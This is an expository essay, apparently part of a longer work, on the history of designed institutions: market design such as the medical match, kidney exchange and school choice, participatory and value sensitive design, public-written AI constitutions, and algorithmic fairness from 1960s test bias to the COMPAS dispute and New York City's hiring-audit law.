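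Defaults have remained a problem. In June 2026 the FCC sold 200 licences to seven bidders for $3.57 billion (FCC, *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses Closes*, 2026). The licences had sat unused since bidders in a 2014 auction defaulted on them or withdrew their bids (FCC 2026).

Roth concludes from the auctions and the match that market design in general needs experiments and computation as well as theory. He compares it to bridge building, where engineers start from simple physics but must also deal with wind, soil and metal fatigue. None of his own theorems held in the medical market. He could use them to identify what might go wrong, but he needed computation to find out how often it would.

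Some philosophers go further and deny that theorists deserve most of the credit for the auctions. *How to Build an Institution* (van Basshuysen, 2020) describes their argument that no theorem covered licences worth more together than separately, and that laboratory trials led by Charles Plott of Caltech supplied most of the evidence. This is a fair criticism of the theorists' boasts at the time, but the laboratories were testing designs that theorists had proposed.

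### Kidney exchange

Many patients who need a kidney have a relative who is willing to donate one but whose blood or tissue type does not match. If patient A's relative matches patient B and B's relative matches A, the two pairs can swap. American law forbids paying for organs, so prices cannot be used to match the pairs. In 2004 Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver published a method for finding swaps among many pairs at once. In their simulations of 100 pairs, about 55% of patients could get a kidney from their own donor. The share who could get a kidney rose to about 70% with two-way swaps and 85% with longer cycles, in which three or more pairs exchange kidneys. Surgeons usually carry out all the operations in a swap at the same time so that no donor can back out once their own relative has a kidney, which limits the length of the cycles.

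Ostrovsky and Pathak (2024), in *Working Group Report*, credit economists with helping to raise the number of kidney exchange transplants in the United States more than a hundredfold, to over 1,000 a year. Lentine, Smith and colleagues, in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, count 6,419 transplants from living donors in 2024. Exchanges accounted for 23.4% of these, or about 1,500, which was roughly 5% of all American kidney transplants that year. Not every match leads to an operation. In Britain's sharing scheme, 72% of identified transplants go ahead, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Living Donor Kidney Transplantation 2024/25*.

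### California's electricity market

California opened a wholesale electricity market in 1998 but kept household prices regulated. In 2000 demand rose, supply was short, and some generators and traders pushed prices up further by withholding power. By December wholesale prices were about ten times those of a year earlier. A utility that buys power at 30 cents a kilowatt-hour and may charge only 6 cents loses 24 cents on each one, and its customers have no reason to use less. The state suffered rolling blackouts, and its largest utility filed for bankruptcy in April 2001.

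Roth calls the result an "unworkable hybrid" because economists designed some parts of the market while politicians and regulators kept control of others. This explanation could let economists take credit when a market works and blame politics when it fails. But Roth also holds that designers are responsible for detail, and by that standard the gap between the two prices was a design flaw, no matter who insisted on it.

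### Minimalist market design

Roth and the auction theorists worked for clients who already wanted a new design. Sönmez, a young economist with no client, developed a method for outsiders. In *Minimalist Market Design* (2023), he tells designers to find out what an institution's stakeholders want from it, identify which parts defeat those aims, and change only those parts. An outsider rarely knows why every rule is there, so leaving the rest alone reduces the risk of breaking something useful. Officials are also more likely to accept a plan that resembles the institution they meant to build.

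Boston's school assignment reform was an early success for market design. The city had asked parents to rank schools, given as many children as possible their first choice, then filled the remaining places with second choices, and so on. A child who missed a popular first choice often found the second already full, so careful parents listed a safe school first. Sönmez and Atila Abdulkadiroğlu criticised the system in 2003, and in 2005 Boston switched to deferred acceptance, which let parents safely list schools in their true order of preference. England banned rules like Boston's in 2007. Sönmez counts this as evidence for his approach because English officials reached the same conclusion independently.

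Even a small change can have large side effects. Boston kept a rule that gave local children priority for half of each school's seats, but Ostrovsky and Pathak report that under the new system it made almost no difference. The reason was the order in which the computer filled the seats. Suppose 100 local children and 100 others apply for 100 seats at one school, with lottery numbers spread evenly across both groups:

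| | Local children admitted | Others admitted |
|---|---|---|
| No priority | 50 | 50 |
| Reserved seats filled first | 50 | 50 |
| Open seats filled first | 75 | 25 |

When the reserved seats go first, the 50 local children with the best lottery numbers take them. The luckier half of the non-local children then take every open seat, because their numbers are better than those of all the remaining local children. The rule seemed to favour local families, and for years few people noticed that it had no effect. Boston dropped it in 2013.

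### Who sets the goal

A common objection to market design is that it treats people's stated preferences as fixed and takes its goals from whoever is in charge. Van Basshuysen's account of the field explicitly assumes that policy goals come from outside it. The match's board, for instance, set Roth three goals: to give people no reason to arrange jobs outside the match, to favour applicants as far as possible, and to leave little room for strategy. Pay was not among them, since hospitals fix salaries before the match, so an algorithm could meet all three goals and do nothing about something participants cared about a great deal. In 2002 young doctors sued, claiming that the match helped to hold down their wages, and in 2004 Congress protected it from such claims.

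Sönmez accepts that most economists judge institutions only by how well the outcomes satisfy people's preferences, but argues that designers can also build in fairness, transparency or priority for particular groups. During the COVID-19 pandemic, he and his colleagues helped 15 American states reserve part of their vaccine supply for groups such as disadvantaged communities. England's education secretary defended the 2007 ban as fairer, saying the old rules had forced parents to play an "admissions game". Computer scientists have since written similar formal definitions of fairness for predictions.

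This reply shows that designers can serve many goals once somebody has chosen them, but it does not help people choose. A minimalist in particular starts from what current stakeholders want. Sönmez limits the method to aims that officials could defend in public, but concedes that a reform may preserve worse aims from the old system. Preferences can also rest on poor information, which is one reason some AI researchers now want to replace them with richer models of value.

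### Why these markets could be designed

The medical match, the spectrum auctions and kidney exchange each have known participants, a definite thing to allocate and a central operator that can change the rules for everyone at once. Failures are easy to see, since hospitals hire too early, licences sit unused or patients go without a kidney. Roth adds that the designers of the match, the auctions and the electricity markets had only about a year between commission and delivery. They could then watch the new rules operate and repair them.

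Good designs often go unused where there is no such operator. Roth told Clement that federal judges have tried perhaps a dozen times in 30 years to stop hiring law clerks too early, and that they broke their own rules each time. Economists have proposed that stock exchanges replace continuous trading with very frequent auctions, which would end a costly race to trade microseconds faster. No major exchange has done so, and exchanges earn money by selling fast connections to the traders in that race.

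Society-level alignment has no operator of this kind, and it also challenges the assumption that people have something to offer that the other side of the market wants. Stability protects people only when that assumption holds, because a blocking pair requires two parties who both prefer each other to their assigned matches. If every hospital came to prefer AI systems to new doctors, a matching that left all the applicants without jobs would still be stable.

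## Participatory and value sensitive design since the 1970s

Around 1970, Scandinavian trade unions began to demand a say in the goals of computer systems because employers were buying them to plan and control factory work. The unions' work with researchers grew into *participatory design*, in which the people who will use a system help to design it. In the 1990s, American researchers developed *value sensitive design*, a method for building values such as privacy into a technology from the start. AI companies have since used similar methods to ask the public how chatbots should behave.

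### The Norwegian metalworkers

In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union, the country's largest, decided to study the new systems for itself. In *The Trade Unions*, Nygaard and Bergo (1975) call the result the first major research project in Norway that a union ran without employers. Kristen Nygaard was already a prominent computer scientist who had helped invent the programming language Simula.

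The researchers first planned to write reports for the union. They soon decided that reports would change little, and redefined a result as any union action that gave members more influence. From 1971 to 1973, groups of metalworkers studied the planning systems in their own factories, with the researchers as advisers, and drew up demands. Because the union controlled the project, workers could choose the questions, including whether to accept a production-control system at all. A joint project might instead have studied how to introduce one smoothly.

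In 1975 Norway's union federation and employers' association signed an agreement on computer systems at work, and in 1977 parliament put similar provisions into the Working Environment Act. Employers had to tell workers and their representatives about systems for planning and performing work, train them, and let them take part in the design. The University of Oslo (2022) traces these provisions to Nygaard's work with the unions. Swedish and Danish unions ran their own projects in the later 1970s, according to the German design foundation Bauhaus Dessau. A 1976 Swedish law also required employers to negotiate with unions before making major changes at work.

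### UTOPIA

These projects mostly helped workers respond to systems that others had designed. In 1981, researchers in Sweden and Denmark joined the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union on UTOPIA, a project to design better ones. The union's members assembled newspaper pages, and computers threatened to replace them or split their craft into simple tasks. According to *Designing Democracy*, a history of UTOPIA, the project's inspirations included Harry Braverman's 1974 book on the degradation of work.

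Written specifications meant little to the typesetters, so the researchers built mock-ups. *Co-operative Design*, a retrospective by people who took part, describes wooden mice, a cardboard laser printer and paper menus. A typesetter could lay out a page with these and notice, for example, that a screen was too small for the job before anyone had paid for a real one. The group also used a box of waxed cards to rearrange the work, such as who cropped the pictures and who approved the page.

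The project ended in 1985. The Stockholm newspaper *Aftonbladet* used a pilot version of an image-processing tool, but the participants considered the methods and the experience more important. Designers worldwide now use cheap mock-ups. The typesetters did less well, because desktop publishing soon let journalists and editors lay out pages themselves.

In 1992 Philip Kraft and Jørgen Bansler argued that the Scandinavian projects had had little effect on ordinary workplaces. The agreements and laws are good evidence of national influence, but a right to take part does not guarantee that workers use it or that managers listen. *Bargaining and Participation in Norway* found that the laws of the 1970s had survived but their purpose had shifted from democracy towards productivity.

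### Value sensitive design and browser cookies

Most technologies also affect people who have no union to represent them. Batya Friedman, a researcher at the University of Washington, began developing value sensitive design in the mid-1990s and set it out with Peter Kahn and Alan Borning in *Value Sensitive Design*. They distinguish *direct stakeholders*, who use a system, from *indirect stakeholders*, who never use it but are affected by it. Doctors are direct stakeholders in a hospital's records system, and most patients are indirect ones.

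Designers carry out three kinds of investigation and return to each as they learn from the others. In *conceptual* investigations, they work out who the stakeholders are and what the relevant values mean. In *empirical* investigations, they use interviews, surveys and experiments to find out how people understand those values and behave in practice. In *technical* investigations, they examine how features of a technology help or hinder a value, and produce new designs.

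Friedman and her colleagues tried this on cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer and can use to track what the visitor does. The value at stake was informed consent. In their conceptual investigation they broke it into five parts, drawing on medical ethics:

| Part of informed consent | What it requires of a browser |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | Tell users what a cookie does, with its benefits and risks |
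| Comprehension | Tell them in a way they understand |
| Voluntariness | Do not coerce or manipulate them |
| Competence | Ask only people able to decide |
| Agreement | Give them a clear chance to accept or refuse |

They then made a technical investigation of how the two main browsers, Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer, changed between 1995 and 1999. By 1999 both gave users more control, but by default they still accepted every cookie without telling the user. Users who turned on warnings learned that a site wanted to store a cookie, but not what the site would use it for. The University of Washington's *Value-Sensitive Design Methods* describes how the team then used the same model of consent to modify the open-source browser Mozilla, so that it listed cookies in a small panel at the edge of the window as they arrived. In the empirical investigation they watched people use prototypes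 and revised the design. They also added a sixth part to the model, minimal distraction, because people who face a question on every page stop reading the questions.

Millions of people now face such questions anyway, because European law requires most websites to ask before they store tracking cookies. The companies that run the sites design the requests, and they have a reason to want people to agree. In a 2020 study of 680 British websites, Midas Nouwens and colleagues found that only 11.8% met a minimal reading of the legal requirements. In their experiment, moving the "reject" button off the first screen raised consent by more than 20 percentage points.

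### Whose values, and who settles conflicts

The cookie project had one main value, on which most people agree. Critics asked whose values designers should follow when people disagree. The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits objected in 2011 that the method had no ethical theory for choosing among values, so learning what stakeholders wanted would not tell designers what was right.

One reply came from UrbanSim, a computer model that projects a city's growth over 20 years or more. It is a distant descendant of the models Douglass Lee attacked in 1973. *Designing for Human Values in an Urban Simulation System* describes its purpose as helping residents and local governments make better-informed decisions about transport and land use. Borning and his colleagues committed to supporting fairness, accountability and democracy. They took no side on values that divide residents, such as cheap housing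 and the protection of farmland, and let people choose which results to examine. This leaves the conflict to local politics, which is reasonable for a planning tool. Chatbot designers have less room to do this, because a chatbot has to answer in some way.

Another reply is a rule of thumb called *value dams and flows*. Designers leave out a feature if even a few people strongly object to it (a dam), and favour features that many people like (a flow). Suppose 30 of 50 office workers would like software that shows who is at their desk, and six strongly object. The designers drop the feature if the threshold for a dam is 10% of the staff, but keep it if the threshold is 15%. The rule makes the choice explicit, but somebody still has to set the threshold.

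Borning himself later criticized the method in *Next steps for value sensitive design*, where Borning and Muller (2012) argued that its theory, and sometimes its presentation, claimed too much. They wanted practitioners to accept that people may hold different values, and to explain the cultural origin of any standard list of values. They also asked researchers to quote participants more fully and be open about their own standpoint. These revisions make it clearer whose values a design contains, but they do not help much when two groups want incompatible things.

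### A constitution written by the public

The AI company Anthropic trains its models with a method called Constitutional AI. A model compares pairs of answers against a written principle, such as "choose the response that is most respectful", and the developers use its choices to train it. The list of principles is called a constitution. Anthropic's staff had written the company's constitution, but in *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) let members of the public write one.

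The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. The participants proposed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. Moderators cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and demands that a constitution cannot meet, such as having the AI report illegal activity.

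Software then sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions and scored each statement:

group-aware consensus = share agreeing in group 1 × share agreeing in group 2.

Huang and colleagues kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so a statement needed about 85% agreement in both groups. Suppose that one group has 70 members and the other 30:

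| Agreement in large group | Agreement in small group | Overall agreement | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Kept |
| 95% | 40% | 79% | 0.38 | Dropped |
| 30% | 95% | 50% | 0.29 | Dropped |

The second statement fails despite a large majority, so the process is not quite the kind of majority rule that *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls it. The score protects the small group from principles it dislikes but, as the third row shows, gives it no way to obtain a principle that only its members want. A minority too small to form its own group lacks even that protection.

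Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on the standard one, and kept everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas, but the public one put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people. The two models scored almost equally on general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability. Human raters found the two about equally helpful and slightly preferred the standard model on harmlessness, by 22 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons.

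Only the constitutions differed, so they must have caused any real difference between the models. But the experiment compared only two documents, so it could not show that public participation made one of them better. Anthropic's staff might have reduced bias just as much by adding a few lines about disability. To test whether participation itself helped, researchers would have to compare several constitutions from the public with several from staff.

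Huang and colleagues also did not directly measure whether the models followed their principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had studied how closely a model follows a specific principle in its constitution, then tested this. Models trained on a constitution did well on principles about what to avoid but struggled with principles about what to do, which make up more than half of the public constitution. Huang and colleagues also left the model to settle conflicts between principles.

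### Whether the public changed deployed models

In March 2024, Anthropic said it had added one principle from the exercise to the constitution of its commercial Claude 3 models. The principle was to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities.

OpenAI tried a different method on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of up to 20 sensitive questions. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. This figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matches people's preferences, because OpenAI had earlier trained the model on data related to human preferences, and some of the agreement could come from that training.

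OpenAI adopted some of the changes that participants' answers suggested. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. It refused to allow more political content tailored to particular people, citing the risk of mass manipulation, and postponed a decision on erotica for adults. Caution was sensible because participants had judged single answers without considering their effects on millions of users. But OpenAI chose the questions, interpreted the replies and made the decisions, and it did not ask participants whether the proposed rules matched what they had meant.

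In a follow-up, *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published about 15,000 criteria that participants had written or rated for judging answers to 986 prompts. Some conflict directly. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion called for avoiding religious commentary unless asked, and another for including the Islamic context. For a shorter version, the researchers kept up to four popular and compatible criteria per prompt, which they admit often favours the dominant views. They then asked 982 people to rank new answers. The answer that scored higher on the criteria won a little over 60% of individual comparisons, while the scores matched the crowd's average order about 75% of the time. OpenAI presents the criteria as a tool for diagnosing how its models behave, so they have not yet given the public any control over the models.

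*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes marking each provision of a constitution as settled, contested or underdetermined, so that lasting disagreements stay visible. Developers would still have to decide what a model does when a contested provision applies.

Evidence from other projects is similarly mixed. *Participatory AI* (2025) describes a case in which people consulted about a tool called Wikinsert rejected automation, and the designers did not build the features those people did not want. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogued 131 participatory AI projects and found that people most often helped define the problem, evaluate the system or oversee it, and less often helped develop or train the model. The catalogue includes only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions, so participation in ordinary AI development is probably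 much rarer. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that AI companies have explored democratic methods but do not seem to have adopted them meaningfully. The disability principle and the political rule are minor exceptions, and both companies were free to ignore the public.

The metalworkers had more power than these participants because they could strike and, after 1977, could also appeal to a law. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken this kind of leverage.

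### Why the results do not add up

Both fields have journals or conferences, trained practitioners and many techniques. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) describes 14 of them, including the model of informed consent and value dams and flows. But researchers cannot easily combine findings from different projects, because each team works out with its own stakeholders which values matter and what would count as success. A study of consent in browsers and a study of page layout at a newspaper, for example, share no outcome that could be averaged or compared. On the five questions, the fields lack an agreed quantity to measure and rarely get feedback from repeated trials. Their client is usually the company or agency that owns the system, and it may not want the findings.

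Few projects have a counterfactual either, because a team that consults people seldom also builds the system it would have made without them. *The Right to AI* (2025) still listed comparisons of participatory and non-participatory systems as something researchers could do. *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop* (Friedman, Harbers and colleagues, 2021) listed evaluating the method and accounting for power among the unsolved problems.

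Some supporters answer that participation is a right, like voting, and does not have to produce better products to be worthwhile. That is a fair reply to a demand for higher test scores, but participants still have an interest in knowing whether they had any effect, and researchers could find out fairly easily. A company could publish its plans before a consultation, and outsiders could later count how many had changed and in whose favour. Computer scientists who study fairness in automated decisions have found it easier to compare results because they reduced fairness to formulas that anyone with the data can calculate.

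## Algorithmic fairness since the 1960s

Researchers have twice tried to define fairness with formulas. American psychologists who studied tests made the first attempt between about 1966 and 1976. They found that their definitions conflicted and mostly moved on to other problems. Computer scientists started again around 2012 and found the same conflict within a few years.

### Fair tests after the Civil Rights Act

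The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned racial discrimination by most employers and by universities that receive federal money. Many of these institutions used tests to select applicants, so the public began to ask whether the tests discriminated. In 1964 an Illinois examiner found that Motorola had discriminated against Leon Myart, a black applicant, because its five-minute screening test made no allowance for unequal backgrounds. The state's supreme court later found that Myart had passed the test, so it declined to rule on whether the test was fair.

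In *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) trace how testing researchers defined unfair discrimination. In 1966 the psychologist Robert Guion defined it as giving people who are equally likely to succeed in a job unequal chances of getting it. But nobody can observe how likely a person is to succeed, so employers have to estimate it, often from the kind of test in dispute.

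Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service proposed a definition of test bias that researchers could check against college records. Colleges use formulas to predict students' grades from their test scores. Under Cleary's definition, a test is biased against a group if the formula consistently predicts lower grades than its members earn. For example, if black students who score 500 earn an average grade of 2.8 but the formula predicts 2.5, the test is biased against them. Cleary compared scores with grades at three colleges and found little evidence of bias. Later, larger studies found that the SAT, the main college entrance test, predicted higher grades for black students than they earned.

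In 1971 Robert Thorndike argued that fairness depends on how an institution uses a test, and proposed that each group's share of places should match its share of capable people. If 50 of every 100 white applicants and 30 of every 100 black applicants could do a job, an employer with room for half of the capable applicants would, under his rule, hire 25 of the white applicants and 15 of the black applicants, even if that required different pass marks.

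### Darlington's proof

Richard Darlington showed in the same year that these definitions conflict. He restated each one as a rule about how strongly test scores may correlate with group membership. Suppose that group membership has a correlation of 0.2 with later performance, and that test scores have a correlation of 0.5 with it:

| Definition | Rule for the correlation between group and score | Value here |
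|---|---|---|
| Cleary's | 0.2 / 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Thorndike's | Same as for performance | 0.2 |
| No difference in scores between equally good performers | 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.1 |
| No difference in scores at all | 0 | 0 |

The first three definitions agree only if the test predicts performance perfectly or if performance is unrelated to group. As the test becomes less accurate, Cleary's definition allows a larger gap in scores between groups, while the third definition allows a smaller one.

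Other researchers added definitions that computer scientists later rediscovered under new names:

| Source | What must be equal across groups | Modern name |
|---|---|---|
| Cole (1973) | Share of capable people who are accepted | Equal opportunity |
| Linn (1973) | Share of accepted people who succeed | Predictive parity |
| Petersen and Novick (1976) | Share of capable people accepted, and share of others rejected | Equalised odds |

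In March 1976 a leading journal devoted a whole issue to test fairness, after which research on formal definitions of fairness almost stopped. By then, several researchers had recognised that the choice among definitions depended on values. Darlington had suggested that institutions openly state how much predicted performance they would give up to admit more people from a disadvantaged group. Nancy Cole concluded in 2001 that thirty years of research had produced no analysis that could show unequivocally whether a test was fair.

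Officials still had to decide how to use the scores. In 1981 the US Employment Service, without public debate, began ranking each test-taker only against others of the same ethnic group. The practice, known as race-norming, became highly controversial, and Congress banned it in 1991.

Testing companies kept a narrower technique, *differential item functioning*. They compare people with the same total score and look for questions that one group gets wrong more often. The technique doesn't require data on how people later perform in college or at work, but it cannot detect a bias that affects every question equally.

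In the 1970s, civil rights and feminist activists objected that insurers' prices were discriminatory. *The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness* (Ochigame, 2020) describes how the industry defended its prices with "actuarial fairness", the idea that each person should pay for their own risk. By this definition, a price is fair if it accurately reflects the person's risk. By the early 1980s, the industry had defeated a campaign for a federal law against charging men and women different prices.

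### The COMPAS dispute

In the second wave, computer scientists studied programs that learn from past records to make predictions about people. The field grew quickly after May 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, a program that many American courts used when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. COMPAS rates each defendant's risk of committing a new offence from 1 to 10.

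ProPublica's reporters obtained defendants' COMPAS risk scores from Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. Among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated 45% of the black defendants as medium or high risk, but only 23% of the white ones. Among those who were rearrested, it had rated 28% of the black defendants and 48% of the white ones as low risk. These figures were correct, but so were those in the reply from Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS. Northpointe said its ratings meant the same for both races, since about six in ten people rated medium or high risk were rearrested, whether they were black or white.

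To see how this can happen, suppose that a court uses a program to flag risky defendants in two groups of 600. A *confusion table* sorts the defendants by what the program predicted and what they did:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and rearrested (true positives) | 210 | 126 |
| Flagged but not rearrested (false positives) | 140 | 84 |
| Not flagged but rearrested (false negatives) | 90 | 54 |
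| Neither flagged nor rearrested (true negatives) | 160 | 336 |

The *base rate*, *p*, is the share of a group that is rearrested, which is 50% in group A and 30% in group B. The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of flagged people who are rearrested, here 210/350 and 126/210, or 60% in each group. A program with equal PPVs across groups has *predictive parity*. *Calibration* is the similar requirement that each score, such as a 7, mean the same risk in both groups.

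ProPublica's measures separate people by whether they were rearrested. The *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share of rearrested people whom the program failed to flag, which is 30% in both groups. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of people not rearrested whom the program flagged. It is 140/300, or 47%, in group A but 84/420, or 20%, in group B.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the general relation. In a group of *N* people, *pN* are rearrested, and the program flags (1 − FNR) × *pN* of them. For every true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Dividing the number of false positives by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who were not rearrested gives

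FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

For the two groups above, this is

group A: (0.5/0.5) × (0.4/0.6) × 0.7 = 47%

group B: (0.3/0.7) × (0.4/0.6) × 0.7 = 20%.

If the base rates differ, at least one of the other three quantities must differ too. In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones. Wherever COMPAS had predictive parity, its error rates therefore had to be unequal. The court in the example can only choose which inequality to have:

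| Equal in both groups | Unequal | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV 60%, FNR 30% | FPR | 47% | 20% |
| PPV 60%, FPR 20% | FNR | 70% | 30% |
| FNR 30%, FPR 20% | PPV | 78% | 60% |

In each row, somebody has a reasonable complaint. In the last row, for instance, flagged people in group B are less dangerous than flagged people in group A, but the judge sees the same warning about both.

### What the impossibility results prove

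Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores at about the same time. Unless a program predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate, its scores cannot be calibrated and also have the same average in each group, both for people who later reoffend and for people who do not. As Raghavan (2024) explains in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, this also applies to judges who decide without a program. Like the earlier theorems about voting and trade, the result shows that no method can satisfy every requirement.

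More accurate predictions reduce the conflict. If the example had a PPV of 90% and a false negative rate of 10%, the false positive rates would be 10% and 4%. COMPAS is far less accurate than that. Given one defendant who will be rearrested and one who will not, it scores the first higher only about 70% of the time.

Researchers have also looked for ways around the theorem. A program can meet all the conditions at once if it decides only a subset of cases in which the base rates are equal and passes the rest to a human. But the human then faces the original problem with those cases.

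The theorem does not show which measure matters more, so it could not settle the dispute between Northpointe, which defended calibration, and ProPublica, which defended equal error rates. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, notes that programs of this kind are usually calibrated by default. A developer who never thought about fairness would therefore probably build a program that met Northpointe's standard of fairness.

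The theorem rules out balancing three particular statistics, not fairness in general, as Green and Hu (2018) point out in *The Myth in the Methodology*. The theorem also takes the base rates from the data. COMPAS's data recorded arrests, so if police watch black neighbourhoods more closely, black people will have a higher rate of rearrest for the same behaviour. A calibrated program would then be a poor predictor of behaviour, even though it predicted arrests accurately.

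### Decisions and institutions

A deeper objection is that the dispute was about a single decision. In 2019 the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and colleagues described a "framing trap", in which computer scientists study a program's inputs and outputs but leave out the people and institutions around it. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that even if ProPublica had found no racial gap, courts would still be jailing people for crimes they had not committed, based on scores that defendants could hardly understand or challenge.

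Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness, calls it a category error to ask whether a program is fair on its own. In Kentucky, for example, an audit of the program could not have found why white defendants benefited more than black ones after the state introduced risk scores. The gap arose because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did, not because the scores were more biased than the judges.

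A program may also change what judges are trying to do. Green and Hu list four aims of sentencing: to stop offenders from committing more crimes, deter others, rehabilitate offenders, and punish justly. Officials have good data only on the first, which they measure by repeat offending. A judge who gets a precise-looking number about that aim may give less weight to the other three, even though legislators have not changed the law.

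Green distinguishes *formal* from *substantive* fairness. A college that judges every applicant by the same test is formally fair, even if black applicants went to worse schools. To be substantively fair, it must also consider what made the applicants unequal and what happens to those it rejects. Green therefore recommends reducing both the inequalities that precede the decision and the harm that results from it.

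The second recommendation is easy to apply to courts. Chouldechova mentions a federal risk tool that officials use to target efforts to reduce reoffending, so a high score can bring help instead of a penalty. A false positive then does little harm. Green calls such changes an escape from the impossibility of fairness, which is slightly too strong because the error rates would still differ. If places on a support programme were scarce, people wrongly rated as low risk would have reason to complain. But the stakes would be much lower than when a high score can lead to jail.

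The defenders' best reply is that the formal work exposed a hidden choice. Northpointe had relied on an established standard in its profession. The theorems showed that the company had put one reasonable requirement ahead of another, and others could then ask it to justify that choice. Raghavan also defends fairness measures as diagnostic tools. A large difference in error rates is a reason to investigate, even if a small one does not prove that a system is just.

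Narayanan accepts that it is easier to measure bias in one central program than in the decisions of many separate officials, and he credits the movement with some corrections. Amazon abandoned a CV-screening program that was biased against women, and British police changed a program that had flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods. He thinks such cases are few, because companies and governments are usually willing to fix a statistical disparity but resist costlier protections such as appeals. In the Netherlands, a flawed system for detecting welfare fraud wrongly accused people who had no adequate way to challenge the accusations, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

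Programs might also improve on human decisions. In a 2018 simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that using predictions in bail decisions could reduce crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or reduce the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Racial disparities could fall at the same time. These estimates assume that courts follow the program, but judges in Kentucky used their own discretion in responding to the scores.

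### New York City's hiring law

New York City has tested whether a fairness measure can work as regulation. Its Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and in force since July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use to hire and promote people. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, calls it the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial products. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, employers may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit and they have notified candidates. Employers must have an independent auditor test the tool every year and publish the results.

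The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex, race and ethnicity:

impact ratio = share of the group selected / share selected in the most successful group.

If a tool selects 40% of men and 28% of women, women's selection rate is 0.7 times men's. The law sets no minimum ratio, and National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that employers do not have to act on the result.

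The audit also doesn't measure whether the tool can identify good workers. A lottery would have an impact ratio close to 1. Narayanan suspects that some hiring tools are little better than lotteries. He cites journalists who found that a program that rates job candidates from video gave the same video a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf.

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, since some may not have used automated tools and others may have decided that the law did not apply to them. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that the law covers a tool only if the tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, the most important factor, or a reason to override other conclusions. An employer that thinks its recruiters' opinions matter more than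 the tool's output can publish nothing, and an outsider cannot distinguish it from one that is breaking the law.

The state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, reviewed the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's summary, reports that city officials checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies. It also reports that the city received only two complaints in two years, and that operators correctly directed only three of the auditors' 12 test complaint calls.

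The small number of complaints, like the number of AI incident reports, is a poor measure of how many violations occur. A newsletter from the comptroller, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says that job applicants often do not know an automated tool has screened them, so they have no reason to complain.

The city agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to the audit firm DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In early 2026, a more aggressive commissioner, Samuel Levine, took over the city department that enforces the law, and the mayor gave it more money and staff. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. But most of the department's new rules and proposals concern prices, subscriptions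 and customer service.

Ordinary discrimination law may prove more important. In December 2025 New York State made explicit that an employment practice can be illegal because of its effect, whatever the employer intended. Since January 2026 Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, as National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes. At the federal level, by contrast, President Trump told agencies in April 2025 to give low priority to cases based on discriminatory effects.

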